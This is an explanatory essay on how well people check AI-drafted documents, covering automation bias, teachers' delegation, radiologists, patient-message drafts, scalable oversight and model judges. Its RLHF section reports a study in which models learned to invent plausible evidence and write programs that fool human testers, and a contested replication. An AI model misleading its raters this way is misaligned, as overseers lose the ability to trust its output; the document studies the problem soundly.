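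### When people distrust correct output

People also reject good advice because a machine gave it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a person. Participants forgave a human forecaster's mistakes more easily.

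Both tendencies can occur in the same people. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public identified an object, then saw advice and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The cadets' training and experience appeared to help them resist wrong advice, but not to make them similarly more willing to follow correct advice.

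These rates are far lower than the physicians' two-thirds, and the order of events may be part of the reason. Someone who has already given an answer wants to defend it and notices when the AI contradicts it. The reviewer of a draft usually sees the chatbot's version first, so she has nothing to contradict it with unless she already has a view of her own.

Whether people tend to distrust or accept a machine's output depends on what they have seen of the machine and how well they understand it. Visible mistakes encourage distrust, while good results encourage acceptance, especially if they come first. In a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty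 of the task also mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds two more factors, the design of the software and whether users are accountable for the result.

The evidence on first impressions conflicts. The safety report says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, but three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference to Beck and colleagues' participants. Three tables may be too few to change an opinion of AI formed over years. Participants also had to judge every value separately, with the table in front of them, so they had less need to rely on their general opinion of AI.

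Errors in a draft are usually less obvious than a forecast that turns out wrong, so reviewers ordinarily tend to accept what they read. That can change quickly once they find an error. If the languages teacher discovers the missing lead when she builds the circuit the evening before the lesson, she may go back to the textbook and correct the sentence about the second bulb. She may also decide that the whole plan is unreliable and delete the correct statement that a bulb lights only in an unbroken loop.

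## What happens when the reviewer is expert in only part of the draft?

A teacher who has found one mistake in the circuit plan still has to work out which other sentences are wrong. Royce Sadler, who studied how teachers assess students' work, argued in 1989 that people can judge a piece of work only if they know which standard applies, can compare the work with it, and know what to do about any shortfall. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, apply his account to AI drafts and add that many teachers lack time for the comparison.

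The languages teacher can check the claim about the second bulb against her physics textbook. If the page she reads says that the current is the same all the way round a single loop, she can see that the plan contradicts it. But if the page says only that two bulbs in a row glow less brightly than one, she may think it supports the plan, which also mentions a dimmer bulb. A physics teacher would notice that the book compares two bulbs with one, while the plan compares the second bulb with the first.

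The hydrologist has an easier time checking the part he doesn't know. Once the speaker has sent her CV, he needs no special knowledge to see that it gives 2011 for her doctorate and the draft gives 2009. Getting the right document solves most of the problem for an introduction, but the reviewer of a lesson plan also has to understand the document.

### What teachers in Punjab handed over

Farooq and colleagues interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in the Pakistani province of Punjab between March and October 2026. For each of twelve tasks, they recorded how much of the work each teacher would give to AI. The table shows five of the tasks.

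| Task | No AI | Ideas or checking only | A draft or more | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Marking quizzes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

No teacher accepted an AI draft of a lesson's objectives. Of the nine who accepted AI drafts of lesson plans, eight limited AI to formatting or suggesting the objectives, and the ninth's position was unclear. One teacher let AI propose the activities and their order but decided herself what the pupils should learn. Farooq and colleagues explain that teachers judge the rest of the plan against its objectives. A teacher who took both the objectives and the rest of the plan from the chatbot could confirm that they matched and still teach the wrong lesson. The curators in Karnataka had to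 rewrite the model's objectives extensively, so they would probably agree with the Punjab teachers' caution.

The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The interviewers asked about using AI to format objectives, so a teacher who would have accepted a complete draft had little reason to say so.

The researchers call the general pattern standard-anchored delegation. Teachers hand over part of a task when a standard outside the model defines a correct result and they can state and apply that standard. One computing teacher, for example, would let AI mark longer answers only if they could include the full marking criteria in the request. There are no written criteria for encouraging a struggling pupil, and the two teachers who accepted AI wording for this first told the chatbot about the pupil's situation or weighed its suggestions against that situation.

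Having a standard, such as an answer key, made it possible for teachers to delegate marking to AI, but some still refused. Three of the six government-school teachers would not let AI mark quizzes that had answer keys, because they wanted pupils to see their own effort in the marking. Only one of the six accepted AI marking, compared with four of the five private-school teachers.

Thirteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The teachers described what they did or would do, but nobody observed them doing it. Punjab's schools also prepare pupils for examinations on a prescribed textbook, which gives teachers an unusually clear standard. Where teachers choose more of the content themselves, they may have less to check a draft against.

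### Checking a familiar subject and an unfamiliar one

One of the Punjab teachers, who had taught computer science for 19 years, asked a chatbot for a twelve-question test and compared it with the textbook. Three or four of the questions matched. Some of the others may have been good questions about computing, but his pupils would be examined on the textbook. He might not have noticed the mismatch from his knowledge of computing alone. He kept using AI to write tests and checked them against the textbook.

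A teacher with 17 years' experience in the sciences had more trouble teaching differentiation, an unfamiliar topic, for the IGCSE, an international exam that pupils usually take at about sixteen. The teacher tried twice to teach it with AI support and failed both times. The lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the main textbook. Since then, the teacher has read the textbook first and used AI only after understanding the topic.

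This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't establish whether the chatbot's explanations were false or the teacher couldn't adapt correct ones. It is still a useful example of a professional working just outside what they know. Seventeen years of teaching did not make up for the missing subject knowledge, and the teacher apparently filled the gap by going back to the textbook.

A rural teacher of several subjects used AI to understand concepts and then explained them to pupils in simpler terms. This saves time if the chatbot is right, but if it is wrong, the teacher learns the error as fact and will rely on it when reviewing the next draft. A physics teacher in the study warned that AI can give a polished structure to incorrect content, which a teacher who doesn't know the subject would pass on.

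In *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, Mishra makes a similar argument about new teachers. He discusses interviews by Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson with 57 secondary-school teachers in Sweden and Australia, who had all used generative AI and felt confident with it. They checked, reworked and sometimes replaced what it wrote, often because it lacked information about their pupils or school. Mishra worries that new teachers would not notice that anything needed fixing. This is his own inference, since the interviewed teachers could only describe the faults they had found.

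In *Augmentation or erosion?*, clinical experts assessed GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases, each linking a disease's causes to its signs. They judged 56.0% sufficient for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably do better. But a doctor from another specialty approving all 184 would have had to find the 29 or so inadequate ones, when all of them presumably looked competent.

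### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

More experienced people are better at resisting wrong suggestions, at least within their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on this, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

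| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a supervisor who looked only at those cases could not have told the experts from the beginners. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

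The review gives no figures for the same radiologists working without suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the advice and how much from difficult images. The percentages are a poor guide to hospital practice, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with a real product, and no patient depended on the answers. The difference between the groups is more informative. It suggests that a reviewer working outside their field would do no better than the inexperienced radiologists, who had at least trained in radiology.

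Reviewers may defer to people much as they defer to AI. In another experiment from the same review, researchers gave doctors identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy about as much in both cases.

### Tutors who overrode correct advice

An experiment in education found the opposite problem. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. For example, praise for a student's effort on a problem counted as effective, but a bare "good job" did not. After studying guidelines with examples, everyone judged 20 tutor replies without help and 20 more under each of several conditions that showed them GPT-4's verdict, sometimes with an explanation. The researchers chose the replies so that GPT-4 was right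 about 16 of every 20.

| | Tutors | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Errors when the verdict was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Errors when the verdict was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The tutors resisted wrong verdicts more often than the public, but they also overcorrected, overriding more of the correct ones. Because 80% of the verdicts were correct, they lost more than they gained. With the same habits in both groups, the tutors would have come out ahead only if GPT-4 had been right less than about 57% of the time. Anyone who copied GPT-4 every time would have scored 80%, which neither group reached under any condition.

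This result is weak evidence about experts. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they were no better at the task than the public. They seem to have been more confident in their own judgement than the public without being more skilled. The two groups also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited them, which might explain some of the difference in results. Among the radiologists, by contrast, those with more experience gave better answers when the suggestion was wrong.

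Adding GPT-4's written reasoning made people more likely to follow its verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. It did not significantly change their accuracy, and they spent about eleven seconds on each reply, up from about six. A reviewer who can't judge an argument may gain little from reading it.

Overriding advice helps only if the reviewer's own answer is more likely to be right, and even qualified professionals can find that hard to judge. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. Checking a diagnosis takes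 much of the same reasoning as making one, so an accurate draft may help a doctor less than expected.

### Trust in the part the reviewer can't judge

Suppose that the languages teacher reads twenty claims about words in a draft and finds them all correct. She may then trust its claims about circuits more, and up to a point she would be right to. Imagine that she initially thinks the chatbot equally likely to get 1% or 10% of its claims wrong, so that on average she expects 5.5% to be wrong. Twenty correct claims in a row have a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if the chatbot has the lower error rate, and 0.90²⁰, or about 12%, if it has the higher one. The probability that it has the lower rate is now

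0.82 / (0.82 + 0.12) ≈ 87%

and the share of the remaining claims she should expect to be wrong falls to about 2.2%.

This calculation assumes that the chatbot makes errors at the same rate in both subjects. If its accuracy about Latin is unrelated to its accuracy about electricity, she should still expect 5.5%. A model's accuracy can vary widely between subjects. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues checked were far less accurate about obscure people than about famous ones. The hydrologist faces a similar difference within one page, which covers both a well-documented subject and a little-known speaker. The correct sentence about fossil groundwater is therefore not a good reason for him to trust the biography.

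Whether reviewers extend their trust in this way is harder to establish. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions and Chen and colleagues with five, but neither experiment, as described, included a group that began with wrong ones. Beck and colleagues varied the first three suggestions in their emissions task and saw no meaningful effect, but every table concerned the same subject. None of the three experiments separated material the participants knew from material they did not.

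Researchers could easily test whether trust in one part of a draft spreads to another. They could give language teachers a lesson plan with one part on vocabulary and one on circuits. Every teacher's plan would contain the same errors about circuits, and half of the teachers would also see obvious errors in the vocabulary. If the teachers who saw flawless vocabulary caught fewer of the circuit errors, their trust would have spread from one part to the other.

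### Rewarding answers that sound right

Reviewers who can't check an answer may also affect how future models write. After initial training on text, a chatbot usually goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second program to predict how people rate sample answers, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this process rewards both.

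Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether that happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their reading task, a small language model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In their programming task, another small model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because they already had an answer key for the passages and a full set of tests for the programs.

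Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers, and ten students with Python programming experience judged the programs. Each judge saw a question only once and did not know whether the answer came from a model before or after RLHF. Judges earned more money for correct judgements. The readers had the passage to check answers against, but it averaged roughly 3,700 words and their three-minute limit was too short for that. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

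The models became little or no more accurate after RLHF, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, program trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, program trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
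| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People tried at least as hard with the later outputs. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs themselves had changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the inventions were more plausible after RLHF, and one judge cited made-up economic statistics as the reason for agreeing. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but afterwards they could pass all of a judge's tests and still fail many of the official ones.

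When the researchers instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the original reward was the cause.

### A replication that failed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training set-up may explain much of this result. They examined the original code and found that it cut each passage to a small fraction of its length before giving it to the model. When they used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it classified about 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The program that assigned the rewards was not given the passage, so the rewards could not teach the model to answer correctly and could only encourage plausible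 arguments.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups. With the original code, they got much the same result as Wen and colleagues, as the reward rose and the share of correct answers slipped. They then gave both programs the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, which is no better than guessing between two possible answers, to 72%.

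To separate these changes, they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the full passage had contributed. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so shortening the passages was not enough to reproduce the original result with a newer model.

The replication is also incomplete. Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the models for programming or for the other reading set-up. They did not repeat the tests with human judges either, so the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from these particular models still stands. They also consider it plausible that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. Wen and colleagues told them that the omission was deliberate, because the human judges in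 an earlier study had not seen the whole story either.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how commercial chatbots behave, but the dispute is still useful for understanding reviewing. Without the passage, the program that gave out rewards was like a reader without a textbook, and it rewarded whatever sounded right. When the program had the passage, the same kind of training produced more correct answers. A company that asks people to rate explanations of electric circuits would do well to give them a physics textbook and enough time to consult it.

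### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight methods are ways to supervise a model on work that the supervisor cannot fully judge. To test such a method, researchers need to know the right answer without giving it to the supervisor. Sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, solves this by placing the model between people who know less than it does about the task and people who can judge the result reliably.

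Applied to the lesson plan, a sandwiching experiment would run as follows:

1. The languages teacher works with the chatbot until she believes that the plan is correct. She may use whatever method the researchers want to test, such as questioning the chatbot about each claim.
2. A physics teacher, who has not helped her, marks the finished plan.
3. The researchers compare the result with what a physics teacher would have achieved with the same chatbot. If a gap remains, they revise the method and repeat the experiment.

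Bowman and colleagues ran a first experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered difficult questions by talking to a chatbot they knew to be unreliable. The researchers call the results imperfect but surprisingly good. This was encouraging because the participants had no special tool beyond the conversation itself.

Later attempts to improve on simple conversation have worked less well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that offered people more structured help in judging a model's answers. The second recruited more committed participants and let them search the internet without restriction. The extra help gave people no overall advantage in either study. The researchers note that the model was already highly accurate, which leaves a human partner few errors to correct and many chances to change a right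 answer to a wrong one. The tutors who overrode GPT-4 had the same difficulty.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a design closer to professional drafting. A user without software expertise works with a model on a document that specifies a program, and an expert then judges how well the document matches what the user wanted. The user knows what the program is for, much as the languages teacher knows her class. To mark her plan fairly, even a physics teacher who knows circuits would need to ask her what she wanted the children to learn.

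### Dividing the judgement among specialists

Some questions cross so many fields that nobody can judge the whole answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy from the partial answers of specialists who each know only one field. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it isn't heart disease.

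Suppose a question has four possible answers, each from a different specialty. The researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask only whether the right answer is in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the right answer. If not, they have ruled out one answer, and they check whether the model chose it.

A model that is wrong has picked one of three wrong answers, and the specialist has ruled out one of the same three at random. On average, then, a third of the model's errors will be exposed. If the model chose the ruled-out answer 10% of the time, it was probably wrong about 30% of the time, and its accuracy is about 70%. For K possible answers, the formula is

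accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out answer. With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

The estimate is right on average but less precise than one from full answers. The researchers would need about 386 of these exclusions to match the precision of 100 full answers for a model that is 70% accurate. They would need about 7,100 if there were 16 possible answers and the model were 20% accurate.

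The tests by Yin and colleagues fit this pattern. On a set of medical exam questions, 300 exclusions gave an average estimate of 92.67%, almost identical to the 92.66% from the complete answer key. On a small set of Japanese company reports, which a model had to sort into 16 industries, exclusions alone gave an estimate of about 11% with a standard deviation of around 16 points, too imprecise to be useful. Adding a few full answers made the estimates more stable. The researchers also used exclusions to automatically improve systems built from several model calls, and these systems outperformed versions that people had designed by hand.

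No specialist took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from existing answer keys, so the simulated cardiologists were always right about the heart. Real specialists make mistakes, and their fields overlap. The researchers acknowledge both problems and point to statistical methods that might handle them.

Lesson plans and introductions also rarely take the form of multiple-choice questions. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open problems into that form. For example, when software fails, each engineer can say whether the fault lies in their own component. Similarly, when a lesson goes wrong, a school could ask the physics teacher about the circuits and the class teacher about the timing. But the formula estimates how often a model is right across hundreds of questions, which doesn't show whether the languages teacher's one plan is right. She still needs a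 physics teacher to read the sentences about current.

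## Does drafting with AI still save time once checking is counted?

If the languages teacher asks a physics teacher to read her circuit plan, the physics teacher's time is also part of what the plan costs. Drafting with AI saves time only if

d + c + r < w

where d is the time it takes to request the draft and wait for it, c is the time spent checking it, r is the time spent correcting it, and w is the time it would take to write an equally good document without AI.

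Chatbots have made d very small. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes a system in San Diego that in January 2024 had a draft reply ready an average of 55 seconds after a patient's message arrived. Most of the remaining time goes into c and r. Suppose the languages teacher would need an hour to write the plan herself. If the request takes her five minutes and the corrections take fifteen, she saves time only if she can check the plan in under 40 minutes.

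She can always meet that condition by not checking at all, so a study that reports time saved also needs to report how good the finished documents were.

### The English trial of ChatGPT for lesson preparation

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 259 science teachers from 68 English secondary schools. For ten weeks in the summer term of 2024, teachers in half of the schools used ChatGPT and an online guide to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, while the other half avoided generative AI. In the last five weeks, the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the other group's 81.5 minutes. The Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that co-funded the trial, gives the result a "high security rating" in its summary, also titled *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*.

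The times come from weekly online diaries. According to the study plan that Roy, Aston and colleagues published under the same title, each teacher reported one total for all preparation outside class hours. That total would include time spent checking a quiz from ChatGPT, so the saving should already account for any checking. But the plan describes no separate measure of checking, so the totals would not show how much of it each teacher did, if any. The teachers also knew which group they were in, and their schools had volunteered, which may have affected what they reported.

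The saving is surprisingly large for the amount of use. Poet and Aston, in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, say that teachers typically used ChatGPT for about a third of the lessons, and Roy and colleagues add that they tended to use it for only one or two activities. If all lessons normally took the same time to prepare, a third of them would take about 27 of the 81.5 minutes, and ChatGPT would have had to save 25 of those 27. More likely, teachers used it for the lessons that needed the most work. Many science departments already had slides for the others.

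To compare quality, the researchers asked teachers for the materials from three of their lessons. Five science teachers, who did not know which materials came from which group, scored them on four criteria:

- how clear the materials were
- how well the activities engaged pupils and checked their understanding
- how well they suited the pupils' age and ability
- the quality and accuracy of the science

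The panel then discussed the lessons and ranked them from best to worst. Roy and colleagues found no evidence that the two groups differed. They had planned to rank 40 lessons, but Miller reports in *History with HAL 9000* that the panel ranked only 30, 15 from each group. A comparison that small would probably detect only a large difference. Poet and Aston also caution that teachers chose which materials to send and probably sent the ones they were happiest with.

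The panel judged finished materials, which teachers had already checked and adapted, so the result does not show how accurate ChatGPT's drafts were. It doesn't provide an error count for the finished lessons either. Accuracy was only part of one of the four criteria, so a clear, lively lesson with one false sentence could still rank highly. Miller reports that in three cases where the panel questioned the science, the researchers checked the teacher's ChatGPT transcript and found no inaccuracies.

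Almost all the teachers were science specialists, with nine years' experience on average. Those less confident in the subject matter saved more time than the rest. ChatGPT may have spared them more work, since they would otherwise have had more to look up. They may also have checked less because they didn't notice which statements were doubtful. Poet and Aston warn that checking for accuracy may be a bigger task for such teachers, but the trial did not measure whether they checked.

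The trial used the free version of ChatGPT, which was then based mainly on GPT-3.5. Drafts from a current model would probably need fewer corrections, but no comparable trial has measured how much time they save.

### Time spent on drafted replies to patients

Hospital record systems log each action, so hospitals can time their staff without asking them to keep diaries. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), by Soumik Mandal and colleagues in New York, used such logs to study 75 healthcare professionals who received AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Using a draft shortened the turnaround time by 6.76%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds, which implies that a reply normally took about five minutes.

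The staff chose when to use a draft. They probably picked the better drafts, or used them for simpler messages that would have taken less time anyway, so some of the 20 seconds saved may come from those choices. They used only 19.4% of the drafts, rejecting about four for every one they used. If they also read the rejected drafts, spending more than about five seconds on each would cancel out the saving.

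Mandal and colleagues estimate that reading a patient's message along with an AI-drafted reply takes 135% longer than reading the message alone, so 30 seconds of reading becomes about 70. The researchers could not tell how often staff read drafts without using them. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no reply, and those drafts could only add to reading time.

Studies at other hospitals found no time saved. Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found no change in reading, writing or total reply times during a five-week pilot compared with before it. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that doctors in the San Diego study with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer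 messages.

Even so, the clinicians in Garcia and colleagues' pilot reported a lower workload and less emotional exhaustion. The researchers suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found that many clinicians felt less burdened, even though measured time savings were inconsistent and nearly all drafts needed editing. Easier work benefits tired doctors, but it may be easier partly because they are checking less.

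### How much a clinician would edit

Doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies to patients than writing their own, according to Dartmouth's 2026 press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. The study behind it, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated the amount of editing but did not time anyone. It compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages, counting content found only in the clinician's reply as an addition the clinician would have to make and content found only in the draft as a deletion.

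The best commercial model that Seegmiller and colleagues tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions listing the topics a good reply might cover. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The researchers combined these two shares into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. This treats additions and deletions as equal work, although writing a paragraph may take minutes and deleting one takes a second.

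A good draft can get a low score because clinicians answer the same message in different ways. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, slightly worse than Gemini's. A doctor might send a sound draft that differs from what she would have written, so she might edit less than the score suggests. Most of the 146,000 conversations mentioned in the press release were training data. The researchers tested the commercial models on 100 partly synthetic messages.

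Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says in the press release that a doctor who has to change 75% of an AI-drafted message may spend more time and energy than they would writing it from scratch. He guesses that doctors need to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to bring a substantial benefit. Physicians he works with say that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. These are informed estimates, and the team plans to measure editing time in future work.

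### Errors that remain after a review

The studies of live hospital systems report times, use and opinions, so they leave open how many errors staff sent to patients. A simple formula shows what a review might leave behind. Suppose that a draft contains N claims and that each has a probability e of being wrong. A share f of the claims falls within the reviewer's field, where the catch rate is a, and the rest fall outside it, where the catch rate is b. The expected number of errors left after the review is

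N × e × [f(1 − a) + (1 − f)(1 − b)]

The part in square brackets is the share of errors the reviewer misses. The first term covers familiar claims and the second covers unfamiliar ones.

Imagine a longer version of the circuit plan with 60 claims, of which 3% are wrong on average. The teacher can judge 70% of the claims, or 42, from her own knowledge. She catches 60% of the errors in these and 10% of the errors in the other 18. All of these inputs are invented for illustration. The draft contains 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 errors on average, and after her review there are

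1.8 × [0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9] = 1.8 × 0.55 = 0.99

The 18 unfamiliar claims make up less than a third of the plan but account for about half of the remaining errors.

The average is 0.99 remaining errors per plan, but some plans will have none and others two or three. There is a 0.03 × 0.4 = 1.2% chance that a familiar claim is wrong and she misses it, and a 0.03 × 0.9 = 2.7% chance for an unfamiliar one. If the claims are independent, the chance that no errors remain is 0.988⁴² × 0.973¹⁸, or about 37%, which leaves a chance of about 63% that at least one does.

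The table compares this with looking up all 18 unfamiliar claims, which raises b to 0.9, and with using a better model to write the draft.

| Situation | Errors in the draft | Errors left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the plan | 1.8 | 0.99 | 63% |
| She also looks up the 18 unfamiliar claims | 1.8 | 0.56 | 43% |
| A better model (e = 1%), and she reads as carefully as before | 0.6 | 0.33 | 28% |
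| The same better model, but she reads less carefully (a = 0.3, b = 0.05) | 0.6 | 0.47 | 37% |

In the last two rows, the better model makes two-thirds fewer errors. If the teacher checks less attentively because she rarely finds an error, the number of errors that reach her class falls by only about half. In this example, that is still a slightly larger reduction than she would get from looking up the 18 claims.

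Looking up those claims takes 36 minutes at two minutes each, which is more than the English teachers saved in a week. Using AI doesn't add all of that time, because she would have had to look up many of the same facts to write the plan herself. Still, a teacher working outside her subject could save time by drafting with AI and then lose it by checking the draft properly.

### How much the assumptions matter

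A catch rate of 60% for familiar claims may be too high, since the physicians who reviewed patient messages caught only about a third of the planted errors. With a = 1/3 and the other inputs unchanged, 1.33 errors would remain instead of 0.99.

The formula also gives every claim the same chance of being wrong, but unfamiliar claims may be less reliable, as in the hydrologist's introduction. If the plan still had 1.8 errors on average, but the error rate was 6% for unfamiliar claims and about 1.7% for familiar ones, 1.26 errors would remain.

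The least realistic assumption is that errors occur and are caught independently. If a chatbot writes that bulbs use up current, it may repeat the mistake in the explanation, the quiz and the answer key, and a teacher who believes it will miss all three. Such clustering would not change the average of 0.99 if the error and catch rates stayed the same, but it would usually make the 63% too high, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer plans.

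Like the catch rates that go into it, the formula ignores overcorrection and missing content.

### Weighting the errors by harm

Counting errors treats a wrong date and a dangerous instruction as equally serious. To decide what to look up first, the teacher also needs to consider how much harm each error would do. The benefit of looking up a claim is

e × (increase in catch rate) × h

where h is again the time she would spend to avoid the error. The values of h below are illustrative, and e is 3% for every claim.

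| Claim in the plan | Catch rate without and with a check | h | Benefit of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Latin origin of "circuit" | 0.6 → 0.9 | 10 minutes | 0.09 minutes |
| The year of the first battery | 0.1 → 0.9 | 10 minutes | 0.24 minutes |
| The brightness of the second bulb | 0.1 → 0.9 | 100 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Which cells are safe for children to use | 0.1 → 0.9 | 500 minutes | 12 minutes |

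If each claim takes two minutes to check, she should look up the last two and skip the others. The safety claim ranks first even if she already knows a good deal about safety. With a catch rate of 0.6 before the check, the benefit would be 0.03 × 0.3 × 500 = 4.5 minutes, which is still more than for the second bulb.

The hydrologist has reason to check much more of his introduction. With the speaker's CV open beside the draft, he may need only ten seconds to confirm a date. A benefit of 0.24 minutes is about 14 seconds, so even a minor date would be worth checking.

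In medicine, some errors can do far more harm than others. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Shan Chen and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if a doctor sent them unchanged. A doctor with little time would do better to look for these dangerous drafts than to correct every awkward sentence.

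Some of the most harmful faults are omissions, which the rule can't rank. In an example from the Dartmouth press release, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. In Seegmiller and colleagues' study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in 2% of their drafts.

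## Can another model do the checking?

The languages teacher would need 36 minutes to look up the 18 unfamiliar claims in her plan. She could instead paste the plan into a second chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. A language model used this way is called a model judge. Most of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes cost less than ten cents per document.

### What a model judge receives and returns

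A model judge is usually an ordinary language model with special instructions. A person or a program gives it the draft, a description of what counts as a fault and, ideally, something to check the draft against, such as the textbook chapter on circuits or the speaker's CV. Depending on the instructions, it returns a yes or no, a score from 0 to 10 or a list of faults. If it returns a score, someone has to decide how low the score must be before a person looks at the draft again.

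Without a standard, a judge can use only what it learned in training, which is sometimes enough. Fox and colleagues gave one judge 300 medical texts, about half of which contained a wrong statement, with no source to compare them with. At a setting where the judge flagged 10% of the correct texts, it flagged 51% of the faulty ones. A current model would probably recognise the circuit plan's error about the second bulb, because it is a well-known misconception. But the model would need the CV to check when a little-known speaker finished her doctorate.

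### Why judges overlook missing content

The same researchers built 500 pairs of clinical notes, about consultations that involved no real patients, to test what judges notice. Each pair had a complete note and a copy with one fault. In 298 pairs, the copy left out a fact from the consultation, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. In the other 202, something was added or altered.

The judge read the transcript of the consultation and scored each note separately. The researchers then compared the two scores in each pair:

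discrimination = share of pairs in which the faulty note scored lower + ½ × share of ties

A judge that guessed would get 0.5. One judge got 0.585 on the pairs with missing content. It gave the faulty note a lower score in 27% of them and the same score in 63%, and each tie counts as half (0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585).

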